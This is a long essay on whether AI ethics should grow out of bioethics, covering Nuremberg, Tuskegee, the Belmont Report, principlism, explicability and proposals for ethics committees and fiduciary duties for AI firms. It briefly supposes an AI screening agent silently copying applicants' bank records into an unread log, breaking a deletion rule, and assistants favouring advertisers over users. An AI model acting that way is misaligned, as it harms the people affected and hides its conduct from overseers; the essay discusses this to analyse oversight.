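# Bioethics as a Source for AI Ethics, and the Reach of Human-Subjects Research Rules over Autonomous Systems

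## Bioethics, research ethics and the question about AI

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine, health and the life sciences. It became a field of its own in the 1970s, first in the United States, and now has textbooks, professional staff, committees in most hospitals and a body of law. AI ethics is the study of moral questions in building and using artificial intelligence, in any sector from banking to policing. It is much younger, and many of the ideas it relies on, such as consent, harm and fairness, had long been used in medicine. This history has led to the proposal that AI ethics should grow out of bioethics. A narrower, related question concerns research rules. Researchers must protect the people who take part in their studies, but it is unclear how far that duty extends when an AI system acts on people who never took part in a study.

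The word "bioethics" is older than the field and first had a different meaning. According to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, the German theologian Fritz Jahr introduced it in 1927 for a duty of respect towards all living beings. *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* recounts that the American biochemist Van Rensselaer Potter, unaware of Jahr, coined it again in 1970 as the name for a "science of survival" in the face of environmental crisis. The medical meaning prevailed over both of these because of scandals in medicine.

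### Scandals and machines

Doctors had written codes of conduct since Hippocrates, but those codes covered the treatment of patients who had come for help and offered little guidance on experiments. The gap became plain in December 1946, when American judges at Nuremberg began to try 23 defendants, 20 of them physicians, for murder and torture in experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) recounts how the defence lawyers pointed to American malaria experiments on prisoners and argued that the Nazi doctors had followed common research practice. The prosecution's main scientific witness, the physiologist Andrew Ivy, conceded under cross-examination that no written principles of research had existed in the United States or elsewhere before December 1946, and that the American Medical Association had drawn up its own expressly for the trial.

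The judges convicted 16 of the defendants and, in August 1947, set out ten principles, the Nuremberg Code. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires that the subject have legal capacity, be free from force and deceit, and know enough about the experiment's purpose, duration and hazards to make a real decision. The ninth lets the subject end the experiment. The other eight set duties for the researcher, such as keeping the risk in proportion to the humanitarian importance of the problem. For Shuster, the Code was new because it combined a doctor's duty of care with a right of subjects to protect themselves. No country has adopted the Code in full as law. In 1964 the World Medical Association, the international federation of doctors' organisations, issued the Declaration of Helsinki, which it most recently revised in 2024. The association's *Background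 information on the Declaration of Helsinki* describes the declaration as a high-level statement of principles for research with human participants.

Despite all this, the US Public Health Service continued a study of untreated syphilis in men that it had begun in 1932 with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama. *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, from CDC, the US public health agency that inherited the study, lists 600 Black men, 399 with syphilis and 201 without. The researchers did not infect anyone, contrary to a common belief, according to CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee*. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", did not obtain informed consent, and offered medical examinations, meals and burial insurance in return for taking part. Penicillin was the treatment of choice by 1943, but the researchers withheld it, and some women caught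 syphilis from men in the study.

The reporter Jean Heller broke the story of the Tuskegee study on 25 July 1972, using documents that the whistleblower Peter Buxtun had leaked. The people quoted in her article, which Associated Press' *50th anniversary* (2022) reprints, hardly defend the study. J.D. Millar, the official then in charge, told her that a serious moral problem had existed from the start and that a worse one arose after the war, when penicillin became available and the men did not get it. A colleague said he had no idea why nobody had stopped the programme in 1946. Seventy-four of the untreated men were still alive at the beginning of 1972. The government ended the study that November, after an advisory panel judged its results "disproportionately meager" compared with the known risks. Officials who privately doubted the study had kept running it, which is a strong argument for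 giving someone outside a study the power to stop it.

Bioethics grew out of scandal, but also out of new machines that put doctors in situations their training had not prepared them for. The mechanical ventilator could keep a body warm and its heart beating after the brain had stopped working, just as surgeons were learning to transplant organs. In 1968 a Harvard committee responded with a new definition of death based on the brain, as *An explanation and analysis of how world religions formulate their ethical decisions* describes. In Seattle, more patients needed dialysis than there were machines, and a committee chose among them partly on social and personal grounds. Critics called it the "God committee", and *What if some patients are more "important" than others?* counts it among the first, unfortunate attempts at an ethics committee. *Enhancing the African bioethics initiative* names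 the civil rights movement as a further cause, which fits the 1972 reaction to a study that used poor Black men.

### The Belmont Report and the four principles

In July 1974, Congress passed the National Research Act, which created a national commission to work out the principles that should govern research on people. The commissioners met for four days in February 1976 at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont conference centre, debated for another two and a half years, and produced the Belmont Report. Writers give different dates for the report because the commission finished it in September 1978 but the government published it in April 1979. The US health department records the completion date in *Access Other Reports by the National Commission* and provides the full text online in *Read the Belmont Report*.

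The commissioners settled on three principles and drew a practical requirement from each. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to. It requires informed consent, which depends on information, comprehension and voluntariness. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximising possible benefits and minimising possible harms. It requires a systematic assessment of risks and benefits. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who enjoys its results. The commissioners noted that in the nineteenth century poor ward patients served as subjects while private patients got most of the improved care. Justice therefore requires fair selection of subjects, and investigators may not choose people merely because they are easy to find or manipulate.

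Belmont was about research. In the same year that the government published it, Beauchamp and Childress (1979), in *Principles of biomedical ethics*, offered a set of principles for medicine as a whole. These are the four that students of medicine still learn, and Compost Collective's *Health Care Ethics* (2025), a textbook chapter, explains them roughly as follows:

- Autonomy: respect people's choices, and give them the full and objective information they need to choose.
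- Beneficence: do good, for instance by trying to cure the patient.
- Non-maleficence: do not cause harm, for instance by giving a child a medicine that relieves one complaint and causes a graver one.
- Justice: treat patients fairly, without discriminating by race or gender.

The list differs from Belmont's in two ways. It makes avoiding harm a separate principle, where the commissioners had put it under beneficence, and it narrows respect for persons to respect for autonomy.

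Each of the four principles is a *prima facie* duty, the philosopher W.D. Ross's term for a duty that binds unless a stronger one conflicts with it. Chemotherapy damages the body, so non-maleficence alone would forbid it, yet most people think the chance of a cure matters more. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the duty to save her life outweighs the need for consent she cannot give. This way of reasoning is called principlism, and it takes two steps, which Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, calls specification and balancing. Specifying a principle means turning it into something a person can follow, so that "respect autonomy" might become "tell the patient the risks of this operation before she agrees to it". Balancing means deciding which principle gives way when two conflict, and the principles come with no ranking that would settle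 this in advance. They also leave open to whom they are owed, so *Medical ethics*, an article in the *British Medical Journal*, separately adds "concern for their scope of application". Scope matters a good deal when the people at risk are strangers to the doctor, the investigator or the engineer.

### Doctor and patient, investigator and subject

Clinical ethics deals with the relation between doctor and patient, while research ethics deals with the relation between investigator and research subject and includes the rules for such research. The same person may be both doctor and investigator. A doctor treats a patient for the patient's sake, but an investigator, as Shuster puts it, follows a protocol to test a hypothesis, whether or not the protocol serves the subject's interests. A patient's trust can therefore be misplaced in a study, and research needs safeguards that ordinary care does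 not have.

The line between care and research was disputed from the start. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, reconstruct the argument from the commission's transcripts. Jay Katz, a witness at Senate hearings in 1973, had warned that some physicians were relabelling their experiments as therapy to escape the guidelines. Robert Levine, the commission's consultant, at first thought it impossible to sort medical activities into two mutually exclusive categories, but the commissioners eventually did so. They defined practice as, for the most part, intervention designed solely to benefit an individual patient, with a reasonable expectation of success. They defined research as activity designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and wrote that any activity with an element of research should undergo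 review.

Whether an activity needs review therefore depends on its purpose rather than its danger. Trying a radically new operation on one patient does not by itself count as research, although the commissioners wanted such innovations to move into formal studies early. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the commission's staff, suspected that Congress had assumed research to be riskier than ordinary medicine. He and others thought that some untested therapies might well be more dangerous than a well-designed study. The commissioners shared this worry but did not act on it, partly for political reasons. One of them, Robert Cooke, remarked that a commission with power over medical practice would have caused such a fuss in Congress and the profession that it "never would have been born". Beauchamp and Saghai find that neither the commission, the regulators nor later writers carefully analysed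 "generalizable knowledge", the phrase on which the whole scheme rests.

The distinction survives in the Common Rule, the federal policy on human-subjects research that fifteen US agencies adopted in 1991. The rule protects "human subjects", a term with its own legal definition, and relies on ethics committees that review research involving people before it starts. In the United States these committees are called institutional review boards, or IRBs, and they can refuse to let a study begin. Hospital ethics committees instead help with hard decisions about patients, and they spread after cases such as that of Karen Ann Quinlan and after the body that accredits American hospitals made ethics consultation a requirement, according to *Evidence-based bioethics*. They mostly advise, and a doctor may go against their advice but will have a harder time if things go wrong.

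AI ethics has borrowed from both clinical ethics and research ethics, often without distinguishing between them. The idea that a technology company should owe its users the loyalty a doctor owes a patient comes from clinical ethics. Informed consent to an experiment and review before it starts come from research ethics. Clinical ethics assumes a patient whose interests come first, and research ethics assumes an investigator who knows who the subjects are.

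### What an autonomous system is

Those assumptions are harder to apply to autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. A driverless car, for example, brakes or steers on its own when a cyclist swerves in front of it. A software agent given the goal of filling seats at a conference chooses whom to email, writes the messages, processes the replies and decides whether to follow up. The cyclist and the people who receive the emails bear some of the consequences, though they are not patients and have not agreed to take part in a study.

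Much of AI ethics concerns systems that are not autonomous in this sense. The Catalan journal Revista Idees lists hiring algorithms alongside self-driving vehicles as a source of moral problems, because a program that learns its criteria from biased records may discriminate. If a recruiter reads the program's ranking and makes each decision, the program is not autonomous, though a rejected applicant may still have a serious complaint.

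The word "autonomous" can cause confusion here because it has two meanings. In the Belmont Report, an autonomous person is someone who can deliberate about personal goals and act on that deliberation. A car or an email program is called autonomous only because it acts without a human checking each step, and this sense of the word does not imply that the machine is owed respect.

### Four claims in one proposal

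"AI ethics should grow out of bioethics" can mean at least four things:

1. AI ethics should reason from the four principles, specifying and balancing them in each case.
2. The AI industry should copy the institutions of medicine, such as codes of conduct with penalties, licences to practise and committees.
3. AI ethics should take its agenda, the list of problems it treats as central, from bioethics.
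4. The rules that protect human subjects in research should also protect people on whom an autonomous system acts.

The claim about principles has the most visible support. Mittelstadt counts at least 84 public and private initiatives that had issued statements of AI ethics by 2019, and reports that they had converged on principles closely resembling the four principles of medical ethics. For example, the European Commission's expert group chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability", meaning roughly that people can find out how a system reaches its results. The resemblance shows which principles committees found easy to agree on, but it does not show that those principles can guide anyone who builds software.

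The plainest advocate of the claim about institutions is the philosopher Véliz, in *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics*. She argues that digital technology is now where medicine was in the 1970s, with past scandals and new dilemmas that its practitioners are not trained to resolve. She proposes that every technology company have an ethics committee, which would advise staff and users as a hospital committee does and could block grossly unethical projects as a university's research committee can. She acknowledges that the digital world is more political than medicine and more dominated by private forces.

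*Bioethics as a Governance Practice* cites a list of the topics that occupied the first North American bioethicists: research ethics, death and dying, genetics, reproductive technologies and the control of behaviour. Neither a social network's removal of a lawful post nor a bank's credit model has an obvious place on that list.

The claim about research rules is the most legal of the four, and it could refer either to what the rules already cover or to what they ought to cover. The Belmont commissioners left a related question open. In a footnote, they declined to make policy on "social experimentation" because they thought its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research, and they left the subject to a successor body.

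A person can accept any of these claims and reject the others. Someone might want committees in every AI company but have them work from principles that owe nothing to medicine, or want research rules to cover road tests of driverless cars without having a view on the agenda. Some writers accept most of the claims, such as Panadés and Yuguero (2025), who propose in *Cyber-bioethics* a new discipline for digital health built directly on bioethics. Even so, the claims are connected. Mittelstadt doubts that the principles will achieve much in AI, because the field lacks the institutions that make them work in medicine. If he is right, anyone who defends the claim about principles must also address institutions.

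A middle position is that AI ethics should draw on the principles of bioethics and its long experience of putting them into practice, but should work on the problems that data science raises, such as discrimination and freedom of expression. Someone who holds this view accepts much of what is claimed about principles and institutions but rejects the claim about the agenda. They can take either side on whether research rules protect the cyclist.

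## Whether the four principles of bioethics can guide AI

AI guidelines resemble the four principles of bioethics, but how close the resemblance looks depends a good deal on who sorts the guidelines and how.

### How AI guidelines came to resemble bioethics

The best-known sorting of AI ethics principles is in Floridi and Cowls (2019), *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. They worried that organisations were publishing so many sets of principles that a company could choose whichever it liked. They extracted 47 principles from six prominent documents, including the Montreal Declaration and a report by a committee of the British House of Lords. The four principles of bioethics covered most of these. The rest concerned how an AI system works and who is responsible for it, and Floridi and Cowls grouped them under a fifth principle, "explicability". They had already proposed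 the same five with a larger group in Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*.

The bioethics terms took on new meanings when applied to AI. In a hospital, autonomy is mainly a patient's right to decide about her own treatment, but in the AI documents it mostly concerns how many decisions people should hand over to machines and whether they can take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Beneficence grew to include the survival of the planet. Privacy, which five of the six documents list as a principle, falls under non-maleficence. Floridi and Cowls admit that the documents often use similar terms for different things.

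The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) reports that its expert group presented the guidelines in April 2019, after a draft received more than 500 comments. The guidelines' four principles include explicability but not beneficence. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* reports that the group grounded them in fundamental rights, so their stated basis is not medical. Floridi and Cowls write that the group largely adopted their framework, and disclose that Floridi was a member of the group. The match between the two lists is therefore weak evidence that independent committees arrive at the same principles. The group's four principles also did not get far into law. The EU's AI Act refers to the guidelines in a recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 27*,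 but it names the group's seven more detailed requirements, such as human oversight and technical robustness, rather than the four principles, and describes those requirements as non-binding.

A wider search found less agreement. In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a 2020 report for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 116 documents and found no principle common to all of them. Five came up often: transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. Only justice and non-maleficence are among the four principles of bioethics. In an earlier review of 84 documents by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, the other two, beneficence and autonomy, appeared in 49% and 40% of documents, compared with 87% for transparency, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

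| Bioethics | Floridi and Cowls | EU expert group | Frequent in Ienca and Vayena's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy | – |
| Beneficence | Beneficence | – | – |
| Non-maleficence | Non-maleficence, including privacy | Prevention of harm | Non-maleficence; privacy |
| Justice | Justice | Fairness | Justice |
| – | Explicability | Explicability | Transparency; responsibility |

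The reviews also disagree with one another. According to *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, justice and fairness is the only principle that every review counts as core. Even guidelines that name the same principle may not call for the same policy. Most of the guidelines that Ienca and Vayena read call for transparency, but it is unclear whether a company should achieve it by publishing its source code, its data or something else.

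AI guidelines and bioethics overlap, most clearly on justice and avoiding harm. Working through a case is better than counting documents for testing whether the four principles can guide anyone.

### A tenant-screening agent

Suppose a company rents out 2,000 flats and uses an AI agent to screen applicants. The agent collects their documents, checks their credit records and questions them by message. It rejects those it rates as unlikely to pay, without an employee approving the decision.

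The first step is to specify the principles for this case. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, give the example of turning justice into a rule against using ethnicity or gender to distribute access to resources. That rule applies to flats unchanged. Autonomy might become a duty to tell applicants that a program will decide and which records it will consult. Non-maleficence might become a ban on rejecting anyone because of an eviction case that a court dismissed. Beneficence is harder to specify because a doctor owes it to her patient, but the agent works for the landlord and does not obviously owe the applicant any good beyond honest treatment.

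Specification does not remove every conflict. Some applicants have no credit history because they are young or have just arrived in the country, and the agent would reject them. It could instead read a year of their bank transactions and see that they have always paid their rent. Justice favours doing this, while respect for their privacy counts against it. The second step, balancing, has to settle the matter. Beauchamp and Childress set six conditions for overriding one principle in favour of another, which Sanderson and colleagues summarise. Applied to the bank records, they come out roughly like this:

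1. There must be a stronger justification for the principle that prevails. People without a credit history are among the worst placed in the rental market, which is a reason to put their access to housing first.
2. The override must have a realistic chance of achieving its purpose. The company needs evidence that bank records predict rent payment for this group.
3. No morally preferable alternative may exist. Rent receipts or a former landlord's reference would often do, so the agent should ask for those first.
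4. The infringement must be as small as possible. The agent should read only wages coming in and rent going out, and ignore payments to a pharmacy or a church.
5. The company must minimise the bad effects. It should delete the records after the decision and never sell them.
6. It must treat everyone affected impartially. The agent may not ask for more from applicants with foreign names.

Under the resulting rule, the agent may request bank records only from applicants who have neither a credit history nor other proof of payment, may read two kinds of entry, and must then delete them. The principles have therefore produced a usable rule, even though critics call them empty.

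Still, the conclusion depended largely on facts about renting, and the first condition left the hardest choice open. The justification above was that decisions should benefit the worst-off. Sanderson and colleagues point out that developers may instead aim for the greatest total benefit, and so reach a different trade-off in the same case. A company that counted every avoided default as a benefit might want to read everybody's transactions. Scoring the options numerically does not remove this choice, because someone still has to set the weights, and Sanderson and colleagues note that a degree of egalitarianism is hard to express as a number.

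One remedy is to take the judgement away from the company. In *From AI ethics principles to practices*, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) propose that an independent ethics board with members from several affected groups should interpret the principles for high-risk uses of AI. They develop this method for use in defence. The board would still have to choose between justifications, but unlike the company, it would not profit from the choice.

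### Explicability as a fifth principle

Explicability would entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation. Floridi and Cowls divide it into intelligibility, which is about how a system works, and accountability, which is about who is responsible for the way it works. They think the other four principles depend on explicability, because nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm without understanding what it does.

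A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in its training data only because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to admit could have sent patients with asthma home.

Reductionists reply that the original four principles already cover all this. The hospital should understand its model to avoid hurting people, which is non-maleficence. The applicant needs a reason for her rejection so that she can decide what to do next, which is autonomy, and challenge discrimination, which is justice. Ratti (2025) takes this view in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, holding that explainability reduces to a combination of more general principles. If that is right, adding a fifth principle risks counting the same consideration twice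 when principles conflict.

Defenders of the fifth principle concede that explicability serves the other four, but deny that this disqualifies it. On their account, a principle in bioethics was originally a mid-level norm, more specific than a moral theory and more general than a hospital rule. It had authority because people with rival theories could all accept it. Explicability passes that test, since any plausible theory gives grounds to object when professionals use tools that they cannot understand and whose results nobody is accountable for. There is also a precedent in the "mutuality principle" that bioethicists have discussed, under which people should look for a course that serves all the basic values before they sacrifice one. Because it is about the other four principles, it cannot be derived from them.

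A further objection is that explicability sets a double standard. Doctors often cannot say how they reached a diagnosis, and psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their actions often differ from the causes. Defenders answer that an outsider can usually explain a doctor's decision from her training and the norms of her profession, even when she cannot. This answer is less convincing for a human letting agent, who may have little training and may turn an applicant down on a hunch. But most people would object to that too, which suggests that the demand for reasons is not specific to AI.

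The disagreement is about whether the screening agent would still wrong the people it rejects if everyone knew for certain that it was accurate, fair and harmless, but nobody could explain its decisions. Anyone who thinks it would gives explicability a weight of its own, and anyone who does not is a reductionist. Nobody has that certainty about a real system, so both sides would ask for explanations in practice. They would disagree mainly where a more explainable system is less accurate, because someone must then decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation.

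### Hidden disagreement and fair procedure

During the Covid-19 pandemic, some governments wanted contact-tracing apps to send their data to a central store, where researchers could learn from it. Legal and security experts objected that this put privacy at risk. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* (Nyrup 2021) argues that the episode shows two faults in relying on principles. First, everyone could agree that the apps should do good, but this agreement hid a dispute about how far privacy is itself part of a good life. Second, the principle didn't help people weigh privacy against what researchers could learn.

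Clinical ethics usually handles trade-offs through informed consent, which lets the patient weigh them by her own values. Nyrup argues that this works only when the trade-off falls within one person's life. If enough people share their data, a program can learn to infer private facts about those who refused. The tenant case is similar, because once most applicants hand over their bank records, anyone who declines looks suspicious. Giving each person a veto would be unreasonable, but so would simple majority rule, because some people have more at stake. In the 1980s, for example, gay activists resisted the reporting of HIV infections by name because they had more to fear from a leak than most people did.

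Nyrup therefore turns to public health ethics, which deals with decisions about whole populations. He borrows "accountability for reasonableness", a procedure that Norman Daniels and James Sabin devised for rationing health care. It separates a decision's rightness from its legitimacy. A person can think a defendant guilty and still accept the acquittal, because the trial was fair. For a decision to be legitimate, the people who make it must publish their reasons, rely only on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, and allow appeals and revisions. Some form of regulation must ensure that they do so.

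For the letting company, this would mean publishing its rule on bank records and hearing appeals from people it rejected, with a regulator overseeing the process. That would be a clear improvement on a secret rule, but people would still disagree about which reasons are relevant. The company may think that protecting its income is obviously a relevant reason, and a tenants' group may accept it as a reason to check wages but not to count late payments during an illness. Nyrup accepts that each field would have to settle this for itself and that the procedure would need adapting. The company's authority to decide is also in question, because it only owns the flats, whereas a public health agency has a mandate to decide for a population.

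Nyrup keeps the four principles as a way to state which values are at stake. The EU expert group had taken a similar position. In a passage that *Consider tensions and absolute rights* reprints, the group wrote that there is "no fixed solution" to tensions between its principles and called for accountable deliberation. Its example was predictive policing, which may reduce crime but relies on surveillance.

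Principles may also help by giving developers a common vocabulary and shifting what a profession values. Sanderson and colleagues list both among the advantages of principles, and these objections don't address them. Medicine offers some support for this, since respect for autonomy helped to discredit the maxim that the doctor knows best, which doctors used to follow. A doctor who believes in informed consent checks that the patient has understood instead of just collecting a signature. Similarly, a developer who cares about fairness may notice a problem that no rule covers.

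It is hard to say how much credit the principles deserve for the change in medicine, since Congress passed a law on research and hospitals set up committees in the same years. Culture also changes slowly, and meanwhile a company can publish principles and carry on as before, which critics call "ethics washing". Ienca and Vayena warn that private firms may promote self-regulation to avoid binding rules. The argument from culture is a good reason to have principles alongside regulation, but not in place of it.

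### AI as new moral territory

The objections so far concern how well principles work. Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, objects to starting with principles for AI, because people use AI in journalism, farming and psychiatry, which already have norms. Many of those norms are based on what earlier practitioners learned from their failures. Drafting principles for AI suggests instead that AI is a separate moral domain whose rules have yet to be written.

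Mussgnug builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that each social setting has its own expectations about how information may be shared. A person who confides in a therapist expects confidentiality. Companies have offered mental-health chatbots as a substitute for therapy and then shared users' data for marketing. That expectation of confidentiality is enough to explain why this is wrong, without a new principle of AI ethics. Mussgnug's second example is poverty measurement, where experts test their measures and state the limits of those measures. Developers who estimate poverty from satellite images and phone data often skip both steps, and their models can underestimate extreme poverty.

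On this view, describing AI as new territory is harmful because it leads ethicists to invent norms when they could study existing ones, and lets developers treat those existing norms as optional until someone has translated them for AI. Mussgnug proposes an "integrative AI ethics" that treats an AI system as a new element in an old practice. For the screening agent, this would mean starting with what a letting agent already owes an applicant under housing law and good practice, then asking what changes when a program does the job.

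This is good advice for the tenant case, where existing discrimination law would help applicants more than a new list of principles. It is less helpful where the existing norms are bad, and landlords have a long history of discriminating. Mussgnug allows for this by calling the approach only moderately conservative, meaning that people may depart from an established norm if they justify doing so. But to justify a departure, they need a standard from outside the practice, and the four principles are an obvious candidate.

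In defending principlism, Ratti explains how the four principles could guide AI. Mittelstadt had objected that AI development differs too much from medicine for the principles to have the same effect. Ratti agrees that the likeness is dubious but argues that principlism in AI ethics does not depend on it. Beauchamp and Childress came to base their principles on what they call common morality, the norms that apply to all persons in all places. Building an AI system is human conduct, so those norms apply to it as they do to surgery. Ratti also answers the complaint that principles are too vague to follow. He argues that people weigh principles rather than follow them like rules, and that each community has to work out its own standards from them, much as it does from a constitution.

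If the principles belong to common morality, they already apply to AI, and a community of landlords and tenants can work out what they mean for housing. This partly answers Mussgnug. But it weakens the case for deriving AI ethics from bioethics, because on Ratti's view the principles were never specifically medical, and bioethics mainly offers fifty years of practice in applying them. The view also fits badly with the case for explicability as a fifth principle. Defenders of explicability rely on the older idea of a mid-level norm that rival theories can accept, and a requirement to understand machine-learning models is hard to find in the common morality of all persons in all places.

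In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, a paper on software agents that write and change code, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose that software engineers "go beyond principlism". They argue that principles conflict and have no order of precedence, and that focusing on them neglects other traditions, such as utilitarianism and duty ethics. The first point is familiar, and the second is weak because principlism was meant partly to let utilitarians and believers in duty work from the same list.

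Their survey sorts the concerns in 33 peer-reviewed philosophy papers on AI agents, all published since 2023, into eight themes. Several match the usual guidelines, including responsibility, harm and justice. Others do not, such as how delegating to a machine affects people's own judgement. One concern is "ethical fading", in which people stop noticing that a choice has a moral side. For example, an agent that adds a feature to a program also decides how long the program keeps personal data and whether blind people can use the new screen. A developer then approves the whole change, perhaps without anyone having made those choices deliberately.

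Cheong and colleagues advise teams to decide in advance which choices an agent must refer to a person, to keep the agent's changes small enough to review, and to record who approved what. They have not tested this advice, and they drew their papers from a single database. But they have found a real gap in principlism, since specification and balancing can begin only once somebody notices that there is something to weigh. If the tenant-screening agent copies applicants' bank records into a log file that no employee opens, the rule about deleting them will not help, because nobody will know the agent has broken it.

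## Whether AI development is enough like medicine to copy its institutions

An AI agent that copies bank records into a log file does less damage if someone is responsible for looking for such leaks. Medicine assigns this kind of responsibility through committees, codes of conduct and licensing boards, and Véliz argues that the technology industry should do the same. She reasons by analogy that what helped medicine should help digital technology, because the two are alike in some ways. The argument works only if those similarities include whatever made the institutions succeed in medicine.

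### What Véliz would copy

The similarity Véliz describes is mostly that engineers now need more than a maxim, as doctors did by the 1970s. For most of history, doctors had the Hippocratic advice to do no harm and worked out alone what it required. Google gave its engineers the motto "Don't be evil", which she thinks hardly helps, because almost nobody believes they are evil.

Véliz wants the industry to adopt a code of ethics, set up ethics committees and respect people's autonomy. The code would play the role that the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki played in medicine, where they shaped policy around the world without being legally binding. She wants an independent body to write it, because companies tend to write vague principles and can change them without telling anyone. She thinks a code is needed even where there is legislation. For example, the EU's data protection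 law, the GDPR, covers personal data but offers no guidance on programming ethical decisions into a driverless car.

The committees would educate staff, write and review policy, and advise on particular cases. If the company with the tenant-screening agent had such a committee, its members would teach the engineers why a reliable tenant may have no credit history, and write the rule on which bank entries the agent may read. An engineer who found the log file, or an applicant who thought her rejection unfair, could bring the case to them. Véliz would put at least a technologist, an ethicist, a lawyer, an expert on risk and a member of the public on each committee, and would guarantee their jobs whatever they recommended. The committee would assess every project before launch and follow it up afterwards.

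Véliz thinks the norm of respect for autonomy changed medicine as much as the committees did. Under the American Medical Association's first code, adopted in 1847, patients owed their doctors "prompt and implicit" obedience. The current code gives them the right to refuse treatment, because a patient who prefers a shorter life to a painful treatment is not making a medical mistake. Similarly, people may reasonably prefer a less efficient service that protects their privacy. Véliz objects to companies that change their terms of service without notice, and to apps designed to distract, since few people would list spending more time on Facebook among their life goals.

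Because the digital world is more political than medicine, she suggests adding sociologists and political scientists to the committees. She would also like publicly funded committees to oversee the companies' own. But her concession about politics and private interests may weaken her argument more than these changes allow for. She has shown that technology companies need something like medicine's institutions, but it does not follow that the same institutions would work there.

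Mittelstadt doubts that principles will work in AI as they did in medicine. He argues that AI development lacks medicine's common aims and duty of loyalty, its professional history with settled norms, its proven methods for turning principles into practice, and its strong legal and professional accountability. Véliz could agree with much of this. If AI developers have no licensing boards, that is a reason to doubt that principles alone will restrain them, but hardly a reason against setting up such boards. Medicine had to build its institutions too. The differences count against Véliz only where they come from something about AI work that new institutions could not change.

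### Common aims and the duty of loyalty

Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health, even if they disagree about what health is. The law treats them as fiduciaries, people who have power over someone else's interests and must put those interests ahead of their own. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. They build systems for courts, insurers and landlords, and what suits the buyer may hurt the people the system assesses. Mittelstadt concludes that ethical decision-making is cooperative in medicine but competitive in AI development, where it takes place in companies whose main duty is to shareholders.

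Hospitals and drug companies also have to make money. Mittelstadt answers that they do so under strict regulation that protects patients and research participants. But if regulation restrains commercial pressure in medicine, a legislature could regulate AI companies similarly. Mittelstadt accepts this, and says that if AI ethics led to such a framework, the principles-based approach could count as a success.

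The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed that the law treat digital companies as "information fiduciaries" that owe their users care, confidentiality and loyalty, and Véliz endorses the idea. According to *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020), the proposal had support from both Democrats and Republicans, but critics thought it incompatible with Delaware corporate law.

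Khan and Pozen (2019), the most forceful critics of treating online platforms as information fiduciaries, fear in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that the idea would make people complacent about the platforms' power. In their blog post *Symposium*, they argue that the comparison with doctors fails for Facebook. Facebook's directors already owe a duty to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders as long as only advertisers pay. Facebook provides access to a network, whereas a doctor gives expert judgement on one person's case and needs private information to do it. Patients also understand the basic terms of the relationship, while surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that the company collected data to classify their interests.

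The objection about expertise is weaker against today's AI assistants, because a chatbot that discusses somebody's blood test or debts gives individual advice and needs private details to do it well. The objection about divided loyalty still holds. A doctor in a for-profit hospital has a personal duty to her patient, whatever the directors owe to shareholders, but nobody with a similar duty mediates between an AI company and its users.

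In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) defends a narrower duty. A developer becomes a fiduciary by undertaking to act in the user's interest, if the user reasonably relies on this. Control over the user's interests is not enough, since an employer has that over an employee without being her fiduciary. A company makes the undertaking, even without a contract, by designing an assistant that appears attentive and concerned for the user. Companion apps easily meet this test, and so does a general-purpose assistant that somebody has used for months and trusted with personal details.

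Lange then applies the legal rule on conflicts of interest. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if she can and otherwise keep it from affecting her judgement. If she can do neither, she must stop the activity. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she profits has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds. Likewise, a company that trains its assistant to keep people talking has a conflict of interest even if nobody comes to harm. It could separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the training. Lange doubts this is enough at present, because the measure of engagement is closely tied to what the training optimises, whereas a financial adviser's commission is at least distinct from her advice. Under the rule, a company that cannot separate the two would have to stop training its assistant this way.

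Erickson (2026) points out in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that no such duty currently applies to chatbots, so an assistant could favour an advertiser over the user without the user's knowledge. Erickson would require a platform funded by payday lenders to disclose that funding when a user asks about small-business loans. Erickson answers the objection that a tool cannot be loyal by arguing that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy the tool.

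A duty of loyalty would therefore give users much of what patients have. It would not protect the applicant for a flat, because the letting company is the user and a perfectly loyal agent would serve the company at her expense. Lange's duties are owed to specific beneficiaries, and Lange leaves even conflicts between users for later work. Mittelstadt's first difference still applies to everyone who is subject to someone else's use of an AI system, and their protection has to come from rules that do not depend on loyalty, such as discrimination law.

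### Professional history and norms

Doctors have had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and they have revised their codes after their failures. Mittelstadt finds nothing comparable in AI. The codes of two of the largest computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and theoretical compared with the American Medical Association's. Developers also come from many disciplines with different habits and obligations.

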